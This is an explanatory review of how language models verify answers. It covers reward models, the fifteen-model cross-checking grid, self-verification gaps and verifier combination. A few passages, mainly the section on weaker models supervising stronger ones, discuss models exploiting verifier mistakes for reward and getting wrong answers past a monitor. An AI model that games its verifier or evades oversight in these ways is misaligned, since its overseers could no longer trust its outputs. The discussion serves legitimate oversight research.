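|---|---|
| Majority voting | 86.8% |
| Step scorer, 72B | 88.5% |
| RRM, 7B | 88.7% |
| RRM, 32B | 90.4% |
| Pass@8 | 91.7% |

The 32B RRM removed almost three quarters of majority voting's 4.9-point selection shortfall. But it repeated each of the seven comparisons eight times, so it wrote 56 chains of thought to choose among eight answers from a much smaller model. With one try per comparison, it reached 90.0%. The researchers did not compare the RRM with using the same compute for more votes, and they did not test the direct-verdict models at selection, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from long reasoning.

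The researchers also used RRM to train other models. In one experiment, a 7B reasoning model wrote eight responses to each question, and RRM compared each response with four randomly chosen others. The researchers converted the wins and losses into ratings like those of chess players, which served as rewards. The model's accuracy on GPQA and MMLU-Pro rose steadily, although its training used no answer key. This is better evidence than agreement with preferences, because both tests have answer keys. However, RRM's own training included many pairs labelled with an answer key, and the experiment didn't compare RRM with another scorer.

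In a second experiment, RRM and GPT-4o each labelled 80,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the labels with DPO. Its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, rose from 18.3 to 55.4 with labels from the 32B RRM and to 51.9 with labels from GPT-4o. The margins of error for the latter two scores overlap, so most of the improvement came from having reasonable labels, whichever model produced them.

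The gains of DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 were measured on benchmarks of existing responses. In some of these, the verifier picks the best of several responses, but none tests whether a model improves when it trains on the verifier's rewards. Liu and colleagues leave that test to future work and note that generative verifiers are much slower than scorers, which matters when training requires a judgment of every response.

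### Newer benchmarks and what they predict

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares scorers and generative verifiers on seven sets, including RewardBench 2 and HelpSteer3. At 7B to 8B, scorers were more accurate. One 8B Skywork scorer reached 79.1% on RewardBench 2 and 79.5% on HelpSteer3, but only 53.2% on its worst set. Scorers improved little when scaled to 70B, while generative verifiers improved substantially between 7B and 32B. Critiques may therefore be worthwhile mainly in larger models, which would fit the earlier evidence that a verifier needs some ability to solve the problem.

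Higher scores on these benchmarks may not lead to better models. *R-Align* (2026) trained models with rewards from different generative verifiers and compared the quality of those models with each verifier's scores on HelpSteer3. The verifiers' agreement with the labels correlated at only 0.37 with model quality, while a score that also took account of their reasoning correlated at 0.95. Agreement ranged only from 73% to 76%, which makes a low correlation likely. Even so, verifiers with nearly the same agreement produced models of different quality, and the soundness of the verifiers' reasoning seems to explain much of the difference.

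The evidence on selection is also mixed. In counselling dialogues, *PRMB* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.63 between verifiers' results on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the responses they selected, though this could be chance (p ≈ 0.067). It measured quality by similarity to a counsellor's reply, which is a rough guide. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested verifiers on individual users' preferences. Its rankings correlated at 0.26 with results in best-of-N and 0.37 with results after reinforcement learning, and the two older benchmarks in the comparison did worse.

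Training tests a verifier harder than a fixed benchmark does, because the model learns to produce whatever scores well. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that models can exploit incomplete criteria or mistaken judgments, raising their scores without improving their responses. A benchmark of existing responses cannot reveal this, because those responses did not come from a model trained to score well on the verifier being tested.

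## Fifteen models checking each other's answers

The experiments described so far mostly tested a few verifiers on answers from a few generators. A verifier may do well in such an experiment because it checks well, because the problems are easy, or because the generator makes obvious mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues separated these influences by having 15 models check one another's answers to the same problems. How often a verifier caught an error depended heavily on which model had made it.

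### The design

The 15 models are GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each model served as both generator and verifier, which gives 225 pairings. The 12 benchmarks contain 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 questions that require reasoning in ordinary language, including the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Every question has a known answer, which the verifiers did not see.

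Every model answered each problem 64 times, for a total of about 4.3 million solutions. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its solutions that are correct. The problem's difficulty score is the average pass rate across models, so a high score means an easy problem.

Zhou and colleagues had the verifiers check eight of the 64 solutions, four correct and four wrong where possible. If the eight were picked at random and the generator was right 95% of the time, about two sets in three would contain no wrong answer and so couldn't be used to measure how well a verifier catches errors. Each verifier checked each solution once, writing out its reasoning before the verdict. The main measures are TPR, TNR and the average of the two, called balanced accuracy.

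### Correct answers to hard problems

Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. The share of correct answers that verifiers accepted (TPR) rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest. The share of wrong answers they rejected (TNR) showed no consistent trend.

Their explanation is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls of different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The task is to find the chance that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob picks from six balls, two of them the same colour, and the contents match only if he picks one of those two, so the chance is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, got this right. GPT-4o first counted two of the six outcomes as favourable, but then accepted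 only one specific ball, answered 1/5, and rejected the solution.

Mistakes in the verifier's own attempt at a problem explain a good part of the trend. They became more common as problems got harder, and 39.1% of the rejections of correct answers to hard problems contained one. They don't explain the other rejections, which make up about 60%.

Some rejections of correct answers may be justified. An answer counts as correct if its final result matches the key, but the prompt told the verifier to identify any mistakes in the response. Zheng and colleagues had found with ProcessBench that correct results on harder problems more often rest on flawed reasoning. If a verifier rejects such a solution because of its reasoning, the rejection is reasonable but still counts as an error.

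The answer key can also be debatable. In another example, a question states that platypuses are mammals and asks whether one can infer that they are reptiles. The key gives "Uncertain", presumably because no premise rules out an animal being both. Qwen2.5-72B rejected that answer in favor of "No", and many people would agree. Models gave the key's answer only about 12% of the time, so the question counts as one of the hardest. Other questions with doubtful keys probably end up in the same group, which would lower TPR there even if models checked hard problems as well as easy ones.

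### Wrong answers from strong generators

To compare generators fairly, Zhou and colleagues measured TNR only on problems where every generator had produced at least one wrong answer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. TNR fell similarly as generators got stronger for nearly all verifiers and in all three domains. TPR changed much less, staying mostly above 70% and approaching 100% for the strongest generators.

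The formula for accepted answers (see "How a language model checks an answer, and how checking is measured") converts these rates into what a user would see. The 90% TPR in the table and the generator's accuracy are both assumptions.

| Generator's accuracy | Wrong answers rejected (TNR) | Correct share of accepted answers | Correct share of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 68% | 65% | 9% |
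| 40% | 17% | 42% | 28% |
| 80% | 17% | 81% | 70% |

The first two rows differ only in TNR. Checking raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 65% with the higher TNR, but by only two points with the lower one. The third row is more realistic for a strong generator, which is right more often. In that case, checking adds about one point, and most of the answers the verifier rejects are correct. Even if the verifier accepted every correct answer, the share would rise only from 80% to 83%.

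The generator's strength may not fully explain the drop from 68% to 17%. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family and may share some misconceptions. Lu and colleagues found that checking works particularly well when the verifier and generator come from different families (see "Measuring whether a model verifies better than it generates"). But verifiers from other families also rejected fewer errors from stronger generators, so a shared family cannot be the main reason for the drop.

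Mistakes in the answer keys could contribute too. If the key is wrong, a strong generator's answer may be marked wrong when it is correct, and the verifier is right to accept it. But this could explain the whole drop from 68% to 17% only if at least three quarters of the Qwen3-32B answers marked wrong were correct, which is hard to believe.

### Why these errors are harder to detect

Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak generators make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong generators build a coherent argument on an early mistake. They illustrate this with a problem in which Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes at random, and which asks for the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36, or 13/18.

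Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly and stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd. It then added the probabilities of all the cases, including that one, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, calculated 13/18 and rejected the solution.

GPT-4o overlooked the case in which both pick 2, and reasoned consistently from there. This time Qwen2.5-72B repeated the claim that both numbers must be odd, went through the remaining steps and accepted the solution. It had solved the same problem correctly when it checked Llama's answer, so here it apparently followed GPT-4o's argument instead of working out its own. Solving the problem again misleads a verifier when the problem is too hard for it, but in this case it would have exposed the error.

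One pair of solutions can only illustrate the idea, so Zhou and colleagues also had a language model look for surface-level errors in every generator's solutions. Stronger generators made fewer of them. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because strong generators differ from weak ones in many other ways. The model that looked for errors may also have the weakness under study and miss more of them in well-written solutions. A more informative test would compare how often verifiers reject a single generator's wrong answers with and without a surface-level error.

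Another possible explanation doesn't depend on how convincing a solution is. Weak generators make many different mistakes, while strong ones may mostly reach the same wrong answer to a problem, and the verifier may reach it too. Suppose the verifier always reaches that wrong answer and accepts only answers that match its own. If 80% of a strong generator's wrong answers match the verifier's, the verifier's TNR on that generator is 20%. If only 30% of a weak generator's wrong answers match, the TNR is 70%. This doesn't explain the primes example, where the verifier could get the right answer, but it may explain many errors on harder problems. One could test it by recording the verifier's own answer to every problem.

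The trends held when Zhou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B repeat the mathematics checks with two different prompts, a short one asking it to verify step by step and one telling it to solve the problem first. TPR still rose on easier problems, and TNR still fell with stronger generators. Simply telling a verifier to solve the problem first is therefore not enough to make errors from strong generators as easy to catch as errors from weak ones.

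### How much a verifier's own ability helps

Across all problems, models that were better at solving problems were also better at checking answers, and the relationship was close to a straight line. It changed when Zhou and colleagues looked at problems of different difficulty:

| Difficulty score | Relationship between solving and checking |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 (hard) | In mathematics, balanced accuracy levels off at about 65%. In the other domains, better solvers check no better. |
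| 0.4 to 0.5 (medium) | Checking improves steadily with solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9. |
| 0.8 to 0.9 (easy) | Checking improves with solving ability up to a pass rate of about 90%. Above that, models that solve almost equally well differ widely as verifiers. |

A balanced accuracy of 65% is not much use on hard problems. If a verifier accepts 65% of correct answers and rejects 65% of wrong ones, and the generator is right 20% of the time, only 32% of the accepted answers are correct.

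A developer can choose a verifier for medium problems by how well it solves similar ones. This doesn't work for strong models on easy problems, because nearly all of them can find the answer. They seem to differ in whether they notice a subtle mistake in another model's argument, as Qwen2.5-72B failed to do with GPT-4o's. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* also reports that models are often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks. A developer choosing among strong verifiers therefore has to test how well they check answers.

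"Hard" here means hard for these 15 models. Many of the same problems would be medium difficulty for newer models, and solving ability might then predict checking ability on them. So the plateau may move to harder problems as models improve, though the experiment cannot confirm this.

Using these results in practice requires an estimate of difficulty that doesn't need an answer key. Zhou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B answer each problem eight times and measured how much its answers disagreed. If a share pⱼ of K answers gives result j, the estimate is

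difficulty = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log K.

The estimate is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when all are different, so here a high number means a hard problem. If four of the eight answers agree, two others agree with each other, and the last two are unique, the estimate is 0.58. This measure gave similar findings on problem difficulty and on the verifier's ability. It would still make a hard problem look easy if the small model made the same mistake every time.

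### Choosing a generator and a verifier

Checking helps weaker generators more, up to a point, because their errors are easier to catch. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to check 64 answers per problem and measured the share of correct answers among those it accepted. On 181 mathematics problems with difficulty scores between 0.7 and 0.8, Gemma2-9B started 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B, and checking both models' answers narrowed the gap to 2.5 points. Weak to medium generators gained the most, because GPT-4o rejected many of their errors and still accepted most of their correct answers.

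That range of difficulty is favourable. Over all problems in each domain, checking closed 30–50% of the gap between the weaker and stronger generators for most pairs. The smaller generator also needs a large verifier to be competitive, so the total compute may not be lower.

Using the large model only as a verifier can still save money. On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B answered correctly 93.8% of the time and GPT-4o 95.2%. The Qwen3-4B answers that GPT-4o accepted were correct 95.4% of the time, an improvement of only 1.6 points over Qwen3-4B alone. GPT-4o wrote an average of 193 tokens to check a solution and 482 to write one, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a 2.5-fold reduction. The actual saving is smaller because this comparison leaves out the 551-token solution that GPT-4o has to read before each check. A user would also have to check the answers one at a time and stop at the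 first accepted one, because checking all 64 would take far more tokens than having GPT-4o solve the problem.

A stronger verifier was often not worth its higher price. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B produced similar verification gains on the easiest problems, on the hardest problems, and for strong generators. Both accepted nearly all correct answers on easy problems, neither judged well on the hardest ones, and both missed most of the errors strong generators made. But these gains were also small, with at most about 10 points from checking a strong generator's answers. In these cases, it may therefore make more sense to skip the check than to use the cheaper verifier.

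A small test can show which case applies. Zhou and colleagues split the problems into two halves and measured on the first how accurately Qwen3-32B judged answers from three Gemma models. They then picked the generator whose answers it had judged most accurately, which was the 2B model for easy problems, the 9B model for medium ones and the 27B model for hard ones. On the second half, each choice offered a good balance of accuracy and compute. The test requires problems that have known answers and resemble the ones the user wants to solve.

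### Reasoning models as verifiers

Most of the verifiers in the grid are ordinary chat models, and the Qwen3 models ran with their long-reasoning mode off. Zhou and colleagues chose such models because checking often has to be fast. They also repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in long-reasoning mode, on answers from all 15 generators.

Two of the patterns remained. Both verifiers accepted correct answers more often on easier problems and rejected wrong answers less often when they came from stronger generators. The drop in rejections seems to have been milder than for ordinary verifiers, but long reasoning did not remove it.

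The two reasoning models caught more errors (had a higher TNR) as problems became easier in all three domains, whereas the TNR of ordinary verifiers had no clear relationship with difficulty. This makes sense if long reasoning leads a verifier to work out the answer for itself more often. It will then usually solve an easy problem correctly and notice that the proposed answer is different, however well the solution reads, but its own answer to a hard problem may be wrong too.

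These two models had no special training in checking solutions. Heimdall was trained for it, and rejected at least 91% of the wrong answers from its own starting model when it checked each answer many times. A trained verifier can therefore catch most errors by a generator about as capable as the verifier was before training. The problems and the number of checks were different from the grid's, so it is unclear how much of the difference from the grid's low rates is due to training. Heimdall gave less help to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger solver, which fits the pattern that Zhou and colleagues describe, although Gemini also had less room to improve.

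### An earlier limit on weak generators

In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about weak generators. They found that when unit tests were the verifier, a larger share of the accepted programs from weaker models was wrong. Across several model families, that share fell almost linearly as the model's single-attempt accuracy rose.

The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Zhou and colleagues measured how many of the wrong answers a verifier rejects. Stroebl and colleagues measured how many of the accepted answers are wrong, which also depends on how often the generator is right. Suppose a weak generator is right 20% of the time and a verifier catches 68% of its errors. A strong generator is right 80% of the time, but the verifier catches only 17% of its errors. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers from both, 41%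 of the weak generator's accepted answers are correct, compared with 81% of the strong one's. The verifier catches a larger share of the weak generator's errors, but there are so many of them that more get through.

The same reasoning shows when a weak generator can match a stronger one. When a verifier with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 68% accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by about 2.8. With that verifier, a weaker generator has to be right about 59% of the time to match an unchecked generator that is right 80% of the time. If the stronger generator's answers are checked too, the weaker one has to be right more often than that. Gemma2-9B came close to Gemma2-27B because it wasn't far behind before its answers were checked.

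Unit tests check a program by running it, so neither its style nor a persuasive explanation can affect the result. But they miss errors in cases that nobody thought to test. One program in the study was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the basic tests because they contained only whole numbers. The difference between weak and strong models came largely from the tasks with the poorest tests.

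A language model that reads the code could use clues that unit tests ignore. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs which passed the basic tests but failed the more thorough ones were less readable than correct programs, following instructions about naming, comments and length less well. However, a verifier that relies on such clues would judge how well the code is written more than whether it is correct, and might be easy to fool with a tidy but wrong program.

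### Weaker models supervising stronger ones

The grid matters for scalable oversight, where a trusted but weaker model might be used to check a stronger one. The weaker model would need to catch the stronger model's errors, which are the errors that verifiers missed most often. Better generators make fewer errors, but the number the verifier misses may not fall much. In the earlier table, a generator with 40% accuracy makes 60 errors in 100 answers, and the verifier misses 19 of them. A generator with 80% accuracy makes 20 errors, and the verifier misses 17.

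Training on the verdicts would be harder still. If a model received a reward of 1 whenever the verifier accepted its answer, a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 68% would give correct answers an average of 0.58 more reward than wrong ones. At the same TPR but a TNR of 17%, the difference would be only 0.07. Other things that influence the verifier, such as confident wording, could easily affect the reward more than that, and training would then favour them over correctness.

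A somewhat stronger supervisor would not solve the problem either, since GPT-4o did little better than the 7B verifier at checking strong generators. In the ordinary-language reasoning tasks, both caught fewer than half of the strongest generator's errors, and GPT-4o caught slightly fewer than the 7B model. The weakness seems to lie partly in the method, a single check with a simple prompt.

The grid doesn't test other ways to supervise a model, such as more checks, comparisons between answers, or training that rewards a verifier for raising valid objections (see "DeepSeekMath-V2: checking proofs and the checker's own objections"). It therefore can't show that weaker models are unable to supervise stronger ones. On the other hand, its generators were only trying to solve the problems. A model that had learned to get wrong answers past a verifier would probably be harder to catch.

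## Measuring whether a model verifies better than it generates

Several groups have tested whether language models check answers better than they produce them. Some of their results seem to conflict because the groups measured different things.

### When checking is easier than solving

Puzzles are the clearest case of answers that are easier to check than to find. A four-by-four Sudoku with ten empty cells can be filled in about a million ways (4^10), but checking a finished grid only means confirming that each of its 12 rows, columns and boxes contains the numbers 1 to 4. Factoring is also easier to check than to do. So is some programming, since running a sorting program on a list takes a moment. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly.

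The advantage of verifying over generating depends on the question. Checking that a delivery route is under 100 km is easy, but checking that it is the shortest possible means ruling out all the others. If the proposed answer is that a puzzle has no solution, the checker may have to search for one.

Even when a quick check exists, a model may be unable to carry it out. Song and colleagues gave 288 four-by-four Sudokus to base models, which have only been trained to predict text. Most gained nothing from checking their own solutions, even though the prompt explained how. One exception was Qwen-2 72B, whose accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8% when it discarded the solutions it judged wrong.

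Lu and colleagues compared nine benchmarks and found that checking helped more on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions about science, social science and common sense. Answering those questions takes much the same knowledge as checking the answers. Checking also helped less on matrix multiplication. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shortcut, but one exists, which the models presumably didn't use. To test whether A × B = C, one can multiply both sides by a random vector and compare the results. For 100-by-100 matrices, this takes about 30,000 multiplications instead of a million, and repeating it with new random vectors makes a missed error very unlikely.

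### What a model gains from its own scores

If J(f) is the average accuracy of a model f, and w is a weight that depends on the score the model gives each of its answers, the gap that Song and colleagues measure is

gain = J(f reweighted by w) − J(f).

They usually set the weight to 1 for answers that score above a threshold and to 0 for the rest. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability p, the gain then works out as

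gain = p(1 − p)(TPR + TNR − 1) / (share of answers accepted).

Suppose that p is 40% and that the model accepts 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. It accepts 68% of all its answers, so the gain is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.68, or about 7 points. The gain is zero if the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often. It is also close to zero if p is close to 0% or 100%, even if the verifier is good.

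To measure the gain, the researchers sampled 128 answers per question from base models of the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had each model check each of its own answers once. In one method, the model wrote out its reasoning and then a score from 1 to 10. In another, the score was the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct" without writing any reasoning. The table shows results for the Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8K. The relative gap is the gain divided by the possible improvement.

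| Model size | Single-answer accuracy | Gain, written reasoning | Relative gap, written reasoning | Gain, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3% | 0.0 points | −0.1% | −1.4 points |
| 1.8B | 32.8% | 1.0 points | 3.1% | 2.7 points |
| 4B | 50.2% | 2.1 points | 6.9% | 4.6 points |
| 7B | 53.2% | 1.8 points | 5.5% | 7.4 points |
| 14B | 63.9% | 1.7 points | 8.0% | −5.6 points |
| 32B | 70.3% | 1.8 points | 8.4% | −2.0 points |
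| 72B | 74.6% | 2.5 points | 15.0% | 4.8 points |

With written reasoning, the gain stays at about 2 points for models of 4B parameters and up, while the relative gap more than doubles. Song and colleagues report that the relative gap grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute. Part of this growth comes from the division, since 2 points are a larger share of the errors when fewer errors remain. But the remaining errors are probably harder to detect, so a constant gain still suggests better checking.

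The paper's other experiments support this. With a fixed generator, larger verifiers produced larger gains, and with a fixed verifier, larger generators left less room for improvement. When a model checks its own answers, the generator and verifier grow together, so the two effects roughly cancel. The relative gap did not grow steadily in instruction-tuned Qwen models, so the pattern may be limited to base models.

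In 17 of the 21 models tested on GSM8K, checking without written reasoning produced a larger gain than a written check with a yes-or-no verdict. But it made some models much worse, as the table shows for 14B, while written checks rarely did any harm. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the method without reasoning kept only the top fifth of answers to each question. The written checks were also limited to 512 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about long reasoning.

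Song and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen-1.5 models on the GSM8K answers that the models had accepted as correct, and repeated the process. Within two or three rounds, the gain from checking fell almost to zero, at a similar rate for models from 7B to 72B. Accuracy rose, so the models had learned to directly produce the answers that checking would have selected.

Training also made the answers less varied. For the 7B model, pass@k (pass@N with k samples) rose for small k but fell for large k, apparently because the model had settled on wrong answers that its own checks accepted. This also happened when the 72B model was the verifier, but not when the researchers filtered the answers with the answer key. The selection shortfall at large k probably shrank too, but partly because the model now produced a correct answer to fewer problems.

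### Facts that a model recognises but cannot recall

Filtering answers barely improved accuracy on factual questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of 3,610 Natural Questions items correctly, and filtering added at most 0.3 percentage points. No model gained a full point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model has either learned a fact or not, so checking its answer doesn't help.

*The Future of Facts*, published in May 2026, describes a stage of training at which language models seem to recognise facts that they cannot recall, as people often can with names. Nobody knows how often a model has seen a real fact in training, so the researchers invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. As training went on, they asked the models to state each fact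 and to judge whether a given answer was correct.

The models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. At one stage, verification was well above chance while generation was still near zero. With more training, both improved, and the gap closed in every model except one small one. Training on unrelated facts then reopened or widened the gap, because the models forgot how to produce the facts sooner than how to verify them.

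In a third phase, the researchers replaced the answer in each training sentence with a new one. The models began to produce the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. This suggests that a model may accept a statement because it has seen the names together. The wrong statements in the paper's appendix pair an invented cure with a real disease such as malaria, and a model can reject these without having learned the invented fact. If the accuracy figures depend on such statements, the early gap may reflect familiarity with the names more than knowledge of the facts.

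The researchers also tested commercial models on real facts from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. The gap appeared mainly for facts with a moderate amount of coverage. For example, GPT-5.4 gives the right score for a basketball game from around 2013 50% of the time. When asked to judge a right score and a wrong one, it accepts only the right one 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither.

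Averaged over the three sets, though, guessing alone may explain the gap. A model that knows nothing would score near 0% on generation but about 50% on balanced yes-or-no questions. A model that knows 45% of the facts and guesses on the rest would judge 45 + 55/2 = 72.5% of statements correctly. The last column below applies this calculation to each model.

| Model | Generation accuracy | Verification accuracy | Expected from knowing or guessing |
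|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

The match is close for every model except GPT-5.4 nano, which refused many of the open questions. There may still be a real gap for some facts. On the basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 judged 84% of statements correctly, compared with an expected 75%, but results on other facts must have offset that advantage.

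The paper's explanation for the different result on Natural Questions is that models had already seen those facts often enough for the gap to close. But even the best model Song and colleagues tested got fewer than half of the questions right. The explanation could still be right if models knew some of the facts well and others not at all, with few in between.

A simpler explanation is that the two studies test verifiers on different wrong answers. Song and colleagues had models judge their own wrong answers, while *The Future of Facts* uses wrong answers supplied from outside the model. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia will reject Auckland but accept Sydney. It gets credit for rejecting Auckland in *The Future of Facts*, but in Song and colleagues' study it would be judging Sydney and would gain nothing by accepting it. Song and colleagues also tested factual questions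 only with the method that uses no written reasoning. Applying their measure to models partway through learning the invented facts would show how much the choice of measure matters.

### Checking itself, its relatives and other families

Song and colleagues studied models with no training in long reasoning. Lu and colleagues included models with such training in a study of 37 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They subtracted the solver's accuracy from the share of accepted answers that are correct. The result is the verification gain when the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. Although the measure pools answers from all questions, it predicted fairly well which of 144 solver-verifier pairs gained most in a test with up to ten attempts per question.

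The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked answers from other models in its family, and largest when it checked answers from other families. Better solvers accepted more of their own wrong answers. For the reasoning models in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, the gain from checking their own answers was close to zero.

Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with their base versions to see what post-training (the training that follows pretraining) changed. In both families, post-training includes reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Post-training raised solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. It also lowered the gain from self-verification and raised the gain from checking other model families' answers. When checking their own work, the post-trained models rejected fewer correct answers but accepted more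 wrong ones.

Better solvers have less room to improve, so a smaller gain from self-checking would not by itself show that they had become worse at it. The higher rate at which they accept wrong answers is more informative, because producing fewer wrong answers wouldn't alone raise that rate.

Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models already check their work while solving. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% of Llama3's and Qwen2.5's. The explanation is plausible, but such phrases don't prove that a model is checking anything, and the comparison covers only four model families.

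An example shows how this could remove the gain. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and its internal check accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it retries until an answer passes, about 82% of its final answers are right. The other 18% are wrong answers that passed the check. If a second check makes the same mistakes, it accepts all of these and accuracy stays at 82%, even though the model checks as well as before. If the second check's mistakes were independent of the first's, accuracy would rise to 93%. A model from another family is more likely to make different mistakes.

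Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled the verifiers' own. They measured resemblance by turning each solution into a list of numbers representing its content and comparing the lists.

However, some of the advantage of checking other families may come from checking weaker models, because the averages do not compare solvers of equal accuracy. For a strong reasoning model, the other families include many weaker solvers, whose errors are easier to catch (see "Fifteen models checking each other's answers"). The effects of post-training have a similar alternative explanation. Post-training improves both the solver and the verifier in self-verification, but only the verifier in cross-family checking. The experiments of Song and colleagues suggest that the gain should therefore be larger in cross-family checking.

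If different models make better verifiers, they might also help to train one another. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models answer each question one after another, each seeing the earlier answers. The models took turns answering last, and the last answer served as the reference in place of an answer key. Each model trained on its own response, with less weight if that response already made the last answer much more likely.

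Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three sets of mathematics problems, and the average gap, as Song and colleagues define it, fell by 26–40%. The training apparently taught the models to produce some answers they could previously only recognise. It is less clear why the weighting helps, since it trains a model more on its responses that predict the last answer poorly.

### The same model with more reasoning

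Base and trained models differ in more than the length of their reasoning. *The Future of Facts* tests the effect of reasoning more directly, with the same commercial models answering and verifying questions at low and medium reasoning effort. The table shows how each figure changed from low to medium effort. The last column gives the odds multiplier, TPR/(1 − TNR).

| Model | Generation accuracy | Correct statements accepted | Wrong statements rejected | Odds multiplier |
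|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% → 45% | 82% → 90% | 64% → 61% | 2.3 → 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% → 31% | 71% → 91% | 54% → 43% | 1.5 → 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% → 64% | 82% → 86% | 83% → 84% | 4.8 → 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 35% → 35% | 78% → 63% | 56% → 63% | 1.8 → 1.7 |

More reasoning left generation unchanged. It made the GPT models more likely to accept statements, whether true or false, and the smallest Gemini model less likely to. In most cases an acceptance was about as informative as before. But a rejection by the GPT models became better evidence that a statement was false, because they rejected fewer true ones.

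As expected, reasoning helps little here, since a model can't work out a basketball score from first principles. The result could be very different on mathematics, where a model can derive the answer. A proper test would turn long reasoning on and off separately for the solver and the verifier, and compare all four combinations on the same math problems.

### Weaver: combining weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to reduce the selection shortfall with Weaver, which combines many imperfect verifiers. Song and colleagues had found that combining even a few verification methods helps. Qwen-2 72B gained 3.7 points on GSM8K when it kept only answers that passed three kinds of check, compared with 2.5 points for the best single check.

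Weaver's main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B to write the answers and a pool of 33 scorers and prompted judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy with individual verifiers differed by up to 37.5%, so a plain average gives poor verifiers too much influence. Weighted combinations beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points when there were enough labelled answers to set the weights, but their accuracy fell by 20.1% when only 1% of the data was labelled.

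Weaver needs few labels because it estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. Suppose half the answers are correct and each of three verifiers is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Let eᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1, where aᵢ is verifier i's accuracy, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. If the verifiers' mistakes are independent, then 2Aᵢⱼ − 1 = eᵢeⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ is how often verifiers i and j agree.

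If verifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%, then e₁e₂ = 0.48, e₁e₃ = 0.16 and e₂e₃ = 0.12. So e₁² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, which makes e₁ 0.8 and verifier 1 90% accurate. The same method, which needs no labeled answers, gives accuracies of 80% for verifier 2 and 60% for verifier 3.

These accuracies determine the weights. If verifier 1 accepts an answer and the other two reject it, the odds that it is correct are 9/(4 × 1.5) = 1.5, or a 60% probability. A majority vote would reject it. Weaver solves a more general version of these equations, in which a verifier can be better at recognising right answers than wrong ones. It first converts all scores to yes-or-no votes and drops the least useful verifiers. It also needs the overall share of correct answers, which it estimates from five to ten labelled questions.

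The method's weak point is its assumption that verifiers make mistakes independently. Two verifiers with the same misconception agree more often than independent ones would, so the method overestimates their accuracy. Lu and colleagues found that similar models tend to accept the same wrong answers, which suggests that this is a real risk.

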